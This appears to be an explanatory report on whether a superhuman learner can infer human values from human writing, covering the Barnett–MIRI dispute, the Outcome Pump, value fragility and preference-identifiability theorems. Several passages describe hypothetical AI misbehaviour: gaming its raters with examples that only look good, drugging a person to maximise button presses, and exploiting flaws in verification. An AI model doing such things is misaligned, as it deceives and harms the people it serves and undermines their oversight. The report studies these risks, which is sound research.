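# Can a system smarter than its authors learn human values from what they wrote?

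## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text supplied by its developers, such as books, news stories and forum threads. It picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument, and also a lot of information about what people approve of and what appals them. Some AI safety researchers hope to use that information, because if a future system already contains a good picture of human values, nobody has to write one out by hand.

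People write mostly about situations they have met or can imagine, but a system far more capable than they are could bring about situations that none of them considered. In this report, the *authors* are the people whose writing a system learns from, and a *superhuman learner* is a system that outdoes them at most intellectual tasks, including prediction. A *novel situation* is one that does not closely resemble any situation described in the authors' text. Could a superhuman learner predict what the authors would endorse in a novel situation, and does its greater ability make this easier, harder or neither? This is a question about *generalisation*, which is how a trained system behaves on cases unlike those it was trained on.

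### How predicting words teaches a program about opinions

In pre-training, the first phase of a language model's training, the model repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. It receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In symbols, the model is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The training procedure computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.02 for a probability of 0.98. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty.

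An author's opinions matter in this exercise, though they aren't an explicit part of it, because they help to predict the author's next words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how with a toy encyclopedia that has three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one list of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. One author writes each article, setting down statements he or she believes.

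Suppose that the lists are equally long, that they share nothing, and that authors pick statements at random. A program that ignores authorship can only give even odds on which list the next statement comes from. But after five A-statements in a row, an A-type author is 32 times as likely as an O-type one, because an O-type author would have had to pick from the A-list five times in a row by chance. A program that infers the author's type can therefore give a probability of 65/66 that the next statement comes from the A-list, which reduces its penalty from 0.69 to under 0.02.

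Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, without labels for who wrote which. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type one, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had a model of several kinds of author and could continue text by any of them, but as a whole it had no consistent model of the toy world.

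Something similar happens with text that real people wrote. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas recounts, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and withheld the star ratings. A single unit learned to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value alone predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was favourable. Setting that value high or low made the network write glowing or hostile reviews. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites work that found that language models represent political perspective along roughly straight lines in their internal activations.

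The training text expresses these opinions many times, and applying an opinion to a new case requires more than repeating it. Andreas also gives a small example of this, a sentence that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the model has no stock ending to copy, and a plausible continuation depends on a guess about what else such an author would believe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) generalizes the idea by defining a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that "persona and situation together predict behavior". If that holds, a new situation changes only one of the two inputs. It is uncertain whether a model understands the persona well enough to predict behavior in that situation.

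### Predicting, reporting and pursuing

A good pollster can forecast a referendum accurately, publish a false forecast, and vote against the majority. Similarly, a machine can predict what people value without reporting it truthfully or pursuing it. Arguments about AI and human values often conflate prediction, truthful reporting and pursuit.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished between an AI that can predict what humans value and one that will report it. The first may be of no use to someone who wants to know how good an outcome is, since it might lie or stay silent. Barnett used the term *value specification* for producing a function that people can consult to learn the value of any outcome. In reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), insisted on a different distinction, between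 what an AI's predictive model contains and what the AI prefers. An older MIRI paper that Barnett quotes illustrates this distinction with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraceptives, because understanding the process that made them does not change what they want.

This report is about prediction. If a system predicts human values incorrectly, its honest answers about them will be wrong, and it will pursue the wrong thing even if it faithfully follows its best guess. Accurate prediction still leaves two other problems to solve, which are getting the system to answer truthfully and getting it to act on what it predicts.

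The separation is hard to keep in experiments, because experimenters see a model's answers and have to infer what it could have predicted. After pre-training, developers use *post-training* to turn the model from a predictor of documents into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as selecting and refining one character from the many that the model learned to simulate in pre-training. On this account, the assistant answers a moral question as that character, and its answer may differ from the model's best prediction of what the people who wrote the training documents would say.

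There is evidence that the difference is real. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with human behaviour before and after post-training. Newer base models (models with pre-training only) match people better than older ones do, but post-training lowers the match in every model family tested, and the loss is larger in newer models. Someone who tested only post-trained models could therefore conclude that newer models are worse at predicting people, even though the base models are getting better at it. However, the losses were largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning, which are quite different from moral judgments about technologies no one has heard of yet. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines the same kind of gap in distinguishing human from machine writing, a task with a known answer. Simple text statistics can establish that the clues are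 present, but models asked directly do poorly, and their errors lean in one direction.

### What people would say now and what they would come to approve

In an invented example, a company offers to transfer a dying woman's memories to her grown son, and he agrees. Afterwards he remembers his first day at school both as the small boy and as the mother leaving him at the gate. He knows what she thought of his father and what her sister told her in confidence forty years ago. The company calls this merging and says that nobody need be lost again.

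Today's training text includes writing about wills, organ donation, grief and the privacy of letters, as well as novels about exchanged minds. This writing supplies words for discussing the case, but it doesn't record what people concluded after living among people who have merged, because nobody has lived among them.

One meaning of "people endorse the service" is that they approve of it in their *current judgement*, which is what they would say now if someone described the situation to them. A researcher could read the description to a thousand people tomorrow and ask whether the law should allow merging, whether the mother has in some sense survived, and whether her sister had a right to refuse. People would give answers, though these would probably shift with the wording ("inherit her memories" sounds gentler than "merge").

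*Reflective endorsement* is what people would approve of after learning more and thinking longer. In the case of merging, they might hear from sons who had done it and from their wives, and might argue about consent for some years. People who recoil from merging today might come to see it as an ordinary part of mourning, and people who welcome it might change their minds on finding that recipients lose hold of their own plans.

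*Constructive Alignment* (2026) writes this as D_refl(τ; θ_T), where τ is the course of events and θ_T is the state of a person's preferences at some later time T. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ when looking back from T. It is high if the person would then prefer some revision of τ that was readily available, and low if the person stably endorses how things went. The measure depends on the horizon T, so judgments after one year and after thirty can differ without either being a mistake.

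The definition has a problem when applied to merging, because the son who looks back from T has his mother's memories, and his approval is partly a product of the procedure he is judging. A person's preferences can also change through habit, pressure or clever persuasion, and we can't tell from a low D_refl which of these was responsible. The phrase "after learning more and thinking longer" is meant to exclude changes that come about in bad ways, but it refers to a process that mostly never takes place.

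Much of the disagreement about whether machines can learn human values comes from people having different kinds of endorsement in mind. In the dispute over whether GPT-4 had shown value specification to be easier than MIRI expected, Barnett's standard was an ordinary person's judgement, and by that standard the model's sensible answers were strong evidence. One reader complained that the two sides were talking past each other. Barnett took human values to be what you get by asking people, while MIRI took them to be the output of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and had longer to deliberate. Someone can consistently hold that a model does well on the first and has barely begun on the second.

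Researchers seldom specify which sense of "values" they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them never define values and use preferences instead. In this research, a preference is typically the choice a person makes between two answers when asked, which is a limited form of current judgement.

At least one developer, Anthropic, deliberately uses both kinds in its published document on how its Claude models should behave. On ethics, Anthropic appeals to a "basin of consensus" that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grow in ways people endorse, in case there is no universal moral truth. On safety, it asks the model to work from its overseers' current wishes "rather than conclusions they haven't yet reached". Under the safety rule, a system that was sure its overseers would accept merging in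 twenty years would still have to respect their refusal today.

### Four possible difficulties

Suppose a superhuman learner has read everything the authors wrote and has to predict what they would endorse about merging. It could go wrong in at least four ways, and the learner's ability may affect each one differently.

The text may lack the information needed to identify its authors' values. Two groups of authors could agree on every case they have ever written about and still have different values. Suppose one group objects to a practice only when it makes someone suffer, while the other also objects to anything that blurs the line between one person and another. If no case in their experience has blurred that line, their writings will look alike, and more writing of the same sort would not tell them apart. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that no amount of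 such data would single out one answer. A sharper reader might still notice traces of the difference that the authors left unintentionally, in their metaphors or in what made them uneasy. How much do such traces reveal, and would a more able learner keep finding more of them or eventually run out?

The learner may generalise differently from its authors, even if the text contains plenty of information. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of an image classifier trained on forks with three to five tines and then shown one with two or six. The new object resembles the training examples in material, shape and lighting, but its number of tines, which is what matters here, is outside their range. People hesitate over whether it is a fork, and networks, according to the post, will quite likely get it wrong. Similarly, a learner might group merging with inheritance and data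 transfer, while the authors, once they thought about it, would group it with death and kinship. Do a learner's categories move further from the authors' as it becomes more capable, or does predicting people well force it to keep an accurate model of theirs?

People may be unable to check the system's answers. A survey can test its predictions of current judgement, but testing a prediction that people would approve of merging after forty years of experience would take forty years. The people who grade the system's answers during training can reward only what looks right to them. Researchers call such graders a *weak supervisor*, meaning a source of training labels less capable than the system being trained. A system trained on these labels may learn to predict what its graders will accept, including their mistakes. As the system becomes more capable, the gap between it and its graders widens,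 almost by definition. Is that gap enough to make the predictions worse, or does it only make it harder for people to tell how good they are?

There may be no settled fact to learn. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older psychological research for the view that in new contexts people form their preferences through reflection, and that these preferences are rarely "waiting to be extracted". If so, the dying woman's son has no hidden opinion about merging for a learner to find. He will form one when he has to, and the order in which he hears the arguments may affect it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Anthropic's document also allows for this possibility, and in that case falls back on its own stated ideals, as people committed to them would refine them on reflection. An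 anthropologist would meet the same obstacle as a superhuman learner. But a learner that talks with millions of people could also influence which opinions they form, and it is not obvious whether greater ability would then leave the obstacle unchanged.

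## The wish to save a mother from a burning building

The worry that human values are too intricate to hand over to a machine is older than language models. Yudkowsky's much-discussed *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a machine that has learned nothing from human writing. The essay shows how much a person would have to spell out if the machine could supply none of it.

### The device, the wish and the patches

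Yudkowsky's machine, the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to "heads" and then tosses a coin will see heads. The user can also set a reset probability for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds for a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the final probability of an outcome o is proportional to P(o) × (1 − r(o)), where P(o) is its ordinary probability and r(o) is its reset probability. The pump can't violate the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too improbable, it breaks down before that outcome occurs.

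The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, but it has scanners and software for matching patterns. He holds up a photograph of her, selects her whole body, and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. When he presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air. This outcome scores very well on the measure he entered, because that measure counts only her distance from the centre.

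The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it raises the probability of a reset to nearly 1. This ought to exclude futures in which the user is horrified and can press the button, but not those in which he can't reach it, such as one where a burning beam falls on him as he stretches out his hand.

Suppose the user had added a patch that forbids outcomes in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. His mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A more careful draft might also forbid crumbling walls and waiting until the fire is out so that a worker can carry out the body. All these patches fail because each records his verdict on one course of events but not what produced the verdict, so it doesn't help with the next one. He rejects the explosion because he foresees that it would leave his mother dead and he doesn't want that, not because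 he has a rule about explosions stored in his head. To be complete, the wish would have to list a verdict for every possible course of events.

Human rescuers need no such table, because blowing up the building never occurs to them. The wish sounds safer than it is for the same reason. Yudkowsky compares it with an episode in biology. Some biologists expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals, eating immature females especially. The biologists had considered only the solution they would have used themselves.

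Readers have objected that the pump might behave better than the story suggests. Firefighters rescue people from buildings far more often than gas explosions throw people out, and the formula above keeps those ordinary probabilities. If an ordinary rescue has a chance of 1 in 10 and the explosion a chance of 1 in a million, the explosion becomes the likelier result only if it is more than 100,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset. Only a steep scale of reset probabilities would create so large a difference. The objection seems right, and it implies that a badly worded wish is more dangerous the more strongly the device favors outcomes that satisfy it.

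### Complexity and fragility

The user wanted his mother to live, unburned and preferably not traumatised, and her distance from the building was a poor measure of that. Yudkowsky supposes that a purple monster might carry her out, which would be worse than rescue by a fireman but much better than burning. The user would accept the death of the family dog, with regret, but he wouldn't trade a stranger's life for hers. It is less clear whether he would trade a convicted murderer's life, or every surviving copy and memory of a Bach fugue, or whether it would matter if she had eighteen months to live anyway.

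The conclusion concerns *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A program that reproduced every judgement a person would make would have a finite length, because a brain is finite. Yudkowsky holds that it would still be long, and that no wish shorter than a whole human morality is safe. He adds that nobody can tell in advance which values a wish will involve. This matters in novel situations, such as the son's merging with his dying mother, which may involve values that the authors have hardly ever had to apply.

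In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a description of human values with one part missing might be worthless, which makes their complexity matter more. He imagined a mind that has nearly all of human morality except boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and repeats it until the end of time. A second mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. A third makes real discoveries, but no one is conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't certain that this case is possible. He claimed that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

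A small calculation shows how the two claims differ. Suppose value has ten components, each between 0 and 1. If total value is their average, a machine that ignores one component can lose at most a tenth of the total. If total value is their product, a zero in one component makes the total zero, however well the machine does on the other nine. In Yudkowsky's examples, value behaves like the product. A machine that ignores a component may well drive it to zero, because it could use that component's resources for the components it does count.

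These examples make it plausible that some omissions are ruinous, but they don't prove it or show how likely a learner is to make one. Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier posts. Much of the 2009 argument is about minds that inherit nothing from people, and there is no reason to expect such minds to have anything like human boredom. A system that learns from text is different, because people complain of tedium in diaries, reviews and letters home, and a model with no grasp of boredom would predict those documents badly. Such a system is more likely to miss values that people seldom had reason to mention.

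### Knowing and caring

The Outcome Pump doesn't know what a mother is, whereas a superhuman learner would. But such a learner could understand the wish perfectly and still have some other goal. In a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger of MIRI attacked an optimistic argument that overlooks this possibility. According to that argument, a machine that misunderstands "fulfil my values", or is too weak to do it, isn't a superintelligence, and nobody built the superintelligence to hate people, so the wish should turn out well.

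Bensinger's explanation depends on the order of events. Programmers write the goals of an early system, which he calls the seed, when neither they nor the seed understands human values in detail. The seed may improve itself until it understands those values better than anyone alive. But its original goals govern every step of that improvement, and discovering what the programmers meant gives it no reason to replace those goals. The programmers also can't consult the finished superintelligence when they write the seed.

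The danger Bensinger describes is that the machine pursues its goals exactly, including the parts that its programmers got wrong. He expects a superintelligence to understand what a person means better than the person does, so he concedes a great deal to the optimist on this report's question.

However, Bensinger thought that understanding would be hard for the seed. A programmer can't tell a machine to start grasping the true meaning of sentences if it can't yet grasp that instruction, and he wrote that linguistic competence was neither easy nor solved. He also pointed out that it is easy to reward a machine for being right about the physical world, because observation can correct it, but hard to reward it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. This second problem is less difficult than it sounds when the machine is learning people's current judgements, since a survey can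 provide the corrections, but no survey can provide them for what people would endorse on reflection.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

By 2023, systems that were nowhere near superintelligent could follow ordinary instructions in ordinary English. Barnett argued that this should change minds about value specification. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. MIRI's writers had claimed that value specification was hard, and the main reason they gave was that values are complex. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its instructions mention only filling a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.
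2. The standard they had in mind was an ordinary person's judgement. The 2007 essay is about the judgements that the user himself would make, and these are already in his brain.
3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person.
4. It does this legibly, in that people can put an outcome to it and read the answer.

Barnett concluded that value specification was easier than MIRI had made it sound. He didn't say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that value specification was completely solved. Someone in the discussion summarized his argument as a very short program that queries GPT for what is good, and Barnett agreed that this was reasonable. If that program works, a machine's builders only have to get the machine to care about the output of one function, instead of installing a whole morality in it.

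The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Barnett supported it with how the model responds when people talk to it about ethics and ask it to do things. This is good evidence about the model's current judgement in fairly familiar situations, because people would quickly have noticed if it tried to save mothers by sending them out of windows.

One objection was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger is slow and lacks the context for the decision, while a language model can be part of the system making the decision and have all the same information. This answers the practical complaint, but it leaves open whether the stranger's judgement, or the model's, would be good enough even with full context.

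### The replies of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because the goal had to be put into an AI's preferences. That was already unreliable, and every added detail was one more thing to get exactly right. A good predictive model helps with this only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might go into the finished device, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work.

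Soares's reply is more relevant to prediction. He didn't dispute that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at answering moral questions. But he wrote that the hard part of value specification had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than working out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. People don't reveal those concepts by answering dilemmas, however sensibly they answer.

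To show that this was an old concern, Soares recalled a scenario of Yudkowsky's. An AI is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what people rate highly. It can test this by constructing an example that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. They will rate it highly, and the AI will conclude that high ratings are its objective. This is a failure of identifiability, because the two hypotheses predict different ratings only in cases that people misjudge.

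Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4, which in long conversations showed a grasp of moral nuances well beyond flat tyres. He said that ordinary people can presumably identify concepts that are robustly worth optimising for, and that GPT-4 can do so nearly as well as they can. He asked Soares to predict something that people can do but that models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028.

Soares answered that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser. He said sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process for finding out what is worth pursuing and letting it run. He framed his prediction as a test on a model trained only on text from before 1990, and warned that small flaws in a model's picture of human reflection could compound. He doesn't think learning human values is especially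 hard if indirect methods are allowed, and he sees most of the difficulty in getting a machine to pursue anything in particular.

So the two men largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do in 2023, but disagreed about whether an ordinary person's moral judgement is a sufficient basis for an AI's values.

### What MIRI had said, and what is true

Much of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky and MIRI believed in the past. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay, calling it a misrepresentation to use the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to predict human values. He wrote that the example isn't about an AI, and that its point is the algorithmic complexity of what one would need to get an AI to want. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting superintelligences to struggle with this, and that he was discussing how hard it is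 to write down what you want. He later clarified that he wasn't claiming that human values are simple either. He thought the important point was that developers now have an explicit way to compute them that takes few resources, and can use it to give feedback during training.

Both have some support in the record. Bensinger's essay supports Yudkowsky's account of what MIRI expected of a superintelligence. But it also treats language as an unsolved problem for earlier systems, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he didn't foresee GPT-4. The thought experiment also spread beyond its original text. A 2012 retelling, *value is complex and fragile*, asks readers to picture an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump, and warns that a mind which did not evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do". Anyone who met the argument in that form could reasonably have thought it was about ignorance, and would have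 been right to revise their view when language models turned out to have common knowledge, such as that cakes don't contain squid.

The dispute has since widened. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in 2025 on the dangers of superintelligence, and that November Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on the website of their company, Mechanize. They complained that AI safety has no standard argument for a critic to answer and no single text that unites its advocates, so they responded to its central figure instead. The word "unfalsifiable" recalls Barnett's request to Soares two years earlier for a testable prediction.

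None of this settles whether a model that answers ordinary questions well has a usable grasp of human values in novel situations. MIRI could be right or wrong about that regardless of how accurate its predictions were. A good conversation with GPT-4 can't show whether the model grasps human values "robustly", to use Soares's word.

### Choosing the best-scoring plan out of many

A person who tests a model with moral questions picks the questions without regard to where the model is wrong. An optimiser searches for the option with the highest score, so options whose scores are too high have an advantage. An error too rare to turn up in a test can therefore determine which option the optimiser chooses.

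Suppose a model scores plans for rescuing the mother. It scores 9,999 in 10,000 plans correctly, and the true values of these plans are spread evenly from 0 to 90 points. The remaining 1 in 10,000 has a feature that the model misjudges, so it scores 100 when its true value is −1,000. Someone who checks the model on 1,000 random plans has about a 90% chance of finding no errors. The next table shows what happens when a machine draws a number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

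| Plans compared | Chance that the winner is a misjudged plan | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 45 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81 |
| 100 | 1% | 78 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −14 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −599 |

A little searching helps a lot. Beyond about a hundred plans, searching further adds very little, because the best ordinary plan can't be worth more than 90. Meanwhile, the chance of meeting a misjudged plan keeps rising. The model and its 99.99% accuracy are the same in every row.

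The example is contrived because it assumes that the worst plans get the best scores. Other kinds of error do less harm. Suppose that the plans' true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of 10 plans then has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The score is about twice the true value in both cases, yet searching harder still finds better plans. The harm depends on whether the model's largest mistakes are bigger than the largest real differences between plans. If value is fragile, some mistakes are very large, because a plan that does well on nearly everything can still be worthless if it lacks one component.

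One way to search less hard is to use a *quantilizer*, a proposed design that chooses at random among, say, the top-scoring 1% of plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the example, about one in a hundred of those plans is misjudged, however many plans the machine looks through, and the average true value stays at about 79. The drawback is that the machine would rarely choose a one-in-a-million plan, and such plans may be the reason somebody wanted a superhuman system.

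Training is also a search, a point Yudkowsky has made about proposals to train an AI to give good advice on alignment. Standard methods let people train a system to solve a problem if they can verify the solution, but these methods also reward the system for finding any flaws in the verification, unless somebody knows a clever trick to prevent it. He made a similar objection to connecting a machine directly to a function that represents human values. The function has to exist physically somewhere, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and a machine optimizing for button presses might do better by drugging the person. The Regret Button has the same problem. Barnett is more hopeful. He thinks that evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing one, and that people can use AI tools without goals of their own to help them evaluate and stay in control.

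Greater ability makes the outcome safer only if the learner's accuracy improves faster than its search widens. In the first example, the chance that a misjudged plan wins is approximately 1 − e^(−Nq), where N is the number of plans compared and q is the fraction that the model misjudges. A more capable learner should have a smaller q, but if it also uses that ability to search, it will have a larger N. If q falls by a factor of ten and N stays at 10,000, the chance drops from 63% to 9.5%. If N also rises by a factor of ten, the chance returns to 63%.

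q is also unlikely to stay the same as the search widens. The first hundred plans for getting a woman out of a burning building will mostly involve ladders, stairs and wet blankets, and the authors' text contains many judgments of such plans. A search that continues to the ten-thousandth or ten-millionth plan may find some that no author ever considered, and how well a model judges plans involving ladders is weak evidence of how well it would judge those.

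## Inferring the values of a person who makes mistakes

A machine that judges plans by a person's values has to work out those values from what the person says and does. People often make mistakes, so the machine also has to decide which of those words and actions express what the person wants and which come from slips, bad habits or confusion.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thought even this problem was wide open. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that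 person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs an account of which behaviour to disregard. Christiano calls this account "the main affair", and he doubts it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

Christiano accepts that crude models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, often assumes that people choose well apart from some random noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano expects this approach to fail for tasks like designing a city or running a company, where human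 errors are more complex.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized the difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a *reward function* R combined with a *planner* p. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. The planner takes a reward function and returns a *policy* π, which specifies an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the policy, and any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π is compatible with it.

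The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. A planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a dieter chooses between cake and fruit on ten evenings and takes cake on seven of them. If we treat each evening as a separate situation, at least four pairs, each combining a set of values with a way of acting on them, fit her choices exactly.

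| Reading | Her reward each evening | How she chooses | Her total, and the best possible | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for what she ate, 0 for the other | Takes the higher reward | 10 out of 10 | What she ate |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for what she ate, 0 for the other | Takes the lower reward | −10, when she could have had 0 | Fruit on the seven evenings, cake on the three |
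| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list | 0, and nothing could change it | Anything |
| Weak-willed | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Takes the higher reward, except when tired | 3 out of 10 | Fruit every evening |

Her friends would probably choose the last reading. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three *degenerate*, because each trivially restates the policy. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since anyone can build the same three pairs from a record of her whole life.

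IRL usually assumes that a person picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, taking cake seven times in ten implies that cake is worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85, more to her than fruit. The model correctly predicts that she will take cake 70% of the time. But a helper that maximised the inferred reward would serve her cake every evening, which is worse for a weak-willed dieter than being left alone.

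Caution can't protect the helper either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. In the dieter's case, rewards run from −1 to 1, so the wrong dessert can lose as much as 2 points. Tossing a coin each evening would limit the helper's expected loss to 1 point, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss.

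### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't eliminate the degenerate readings if we measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity).

Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy, so the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's policy is a million bits long. A degenerate pair consists of that program and a short wrapper, such as "return this policy whatever the reward" or "give a reward of 1 for doing what this program does, then take the highest reward". If a wrapper takes a few hundred bits, all three degenerate pairs are within a few hundred bits of the minimum.

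The weak-willed reading also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. They cite research that found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If they are right, a learner that looks for the simplest pair will pick a degenerate one.

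Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about opposites doesn't depend on this. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits. The opposite of the weak-willed dieter is a woman who wants cake every evening but manages to get it only when she is tired. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

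The theorem is proved, but the claim that sensible readings are much more complex is only a conjecture, and some readers have objected to it. They argue that if a brain contains something like wants and planning, the shortest program for its behaviour might work by running them, and the sensible reading might then be the simplest of all. They add that a similar argument would count against physics. Somebody could propose a "law of nature" that lists every event in history, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless to physicists.

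These objections weaken the argument, and hypotheses that are "nearly as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But nobody has shown that the shortest program for a person would separate wants from mistakes where people would. Replying to a reader's related objection in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) argued that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation the observer chooses, not a fact about the world. A physicist who only wants predictions can tolerate an odd division between laws and starting conditions, but a helper needs the right division between wants and planning because it intends to keep the person's wants and replace the planning.

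### What greater ability adds

The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, which means it can predict everything the person would do. A more capable learner gets closer to this point, but the theorem shows that even then the policy alone does not identify the person's values. This failure of identifiability affects weak learners, superhuman learners and human biographers alike, and greater ability neither causes nor removes it.

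The theorem doesn't prevent a learner from predicting people's current judgement. Christiano's table has an entry for what the dieter would say tomorrow about a son merging with his dying mother, because her answer is part of her behaviour. A capable learner could fill in many such entries without having observed them.

The table also covers what she would say after ten years of reading and argument, and what she would say after ten years in a cult. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the products. To predict reflective endorsement, somebody has to decide which experiences improve a person's judgement and which corrupt it. This again requires separating values from errors, even if every good course of reflection would lead to the same answer.

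### Regret, apology and blame

People also write about their own mistakes and other people's. They admit to eating too much cake, apologise to their sisters, and advise strangers online to leave their husbands. This writing gives a learner much more evidence about people's values than a list of the desserts they ate, because they often say which behaviour they regard as a mistake.

Formally, the theorem still applies, because writing "I shouldn't have eaten that" is also behaviour. The indifferent dieter eats the cake and writes the sentence without wanting to do either. To get further, the learner needs to assume that such sentences are evidence of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. The learner can't get it from observation, because it distinguishes between pairs that predict the same behaviour.

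In *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, Armstrong describes someone who randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. If expressions of regret are accurate, she values the sword more. But the assumption still allows an anti-rational reading in which she wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and lies badly. Suppose we then watch her try to get the sword in many versions of the experiment. A planner that is rational about getting presents but anti-rational about discussing them is more complicated than one that is rational about both, so simplicity now favors the rational reading. The assumption about regret therefore lets us use a lot of other evidence about what she values.

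The assumption isn't always true. Someone who opens a present from a beloved but formal relative will express delight whatever is in the box. People know this, and they write sentences like "she was only being polite". A second post, *Normative assumptions*, on answers and emotions, considers training a machine on statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths. Armstrong objects that the labels are also human answers, from people with their own biases.

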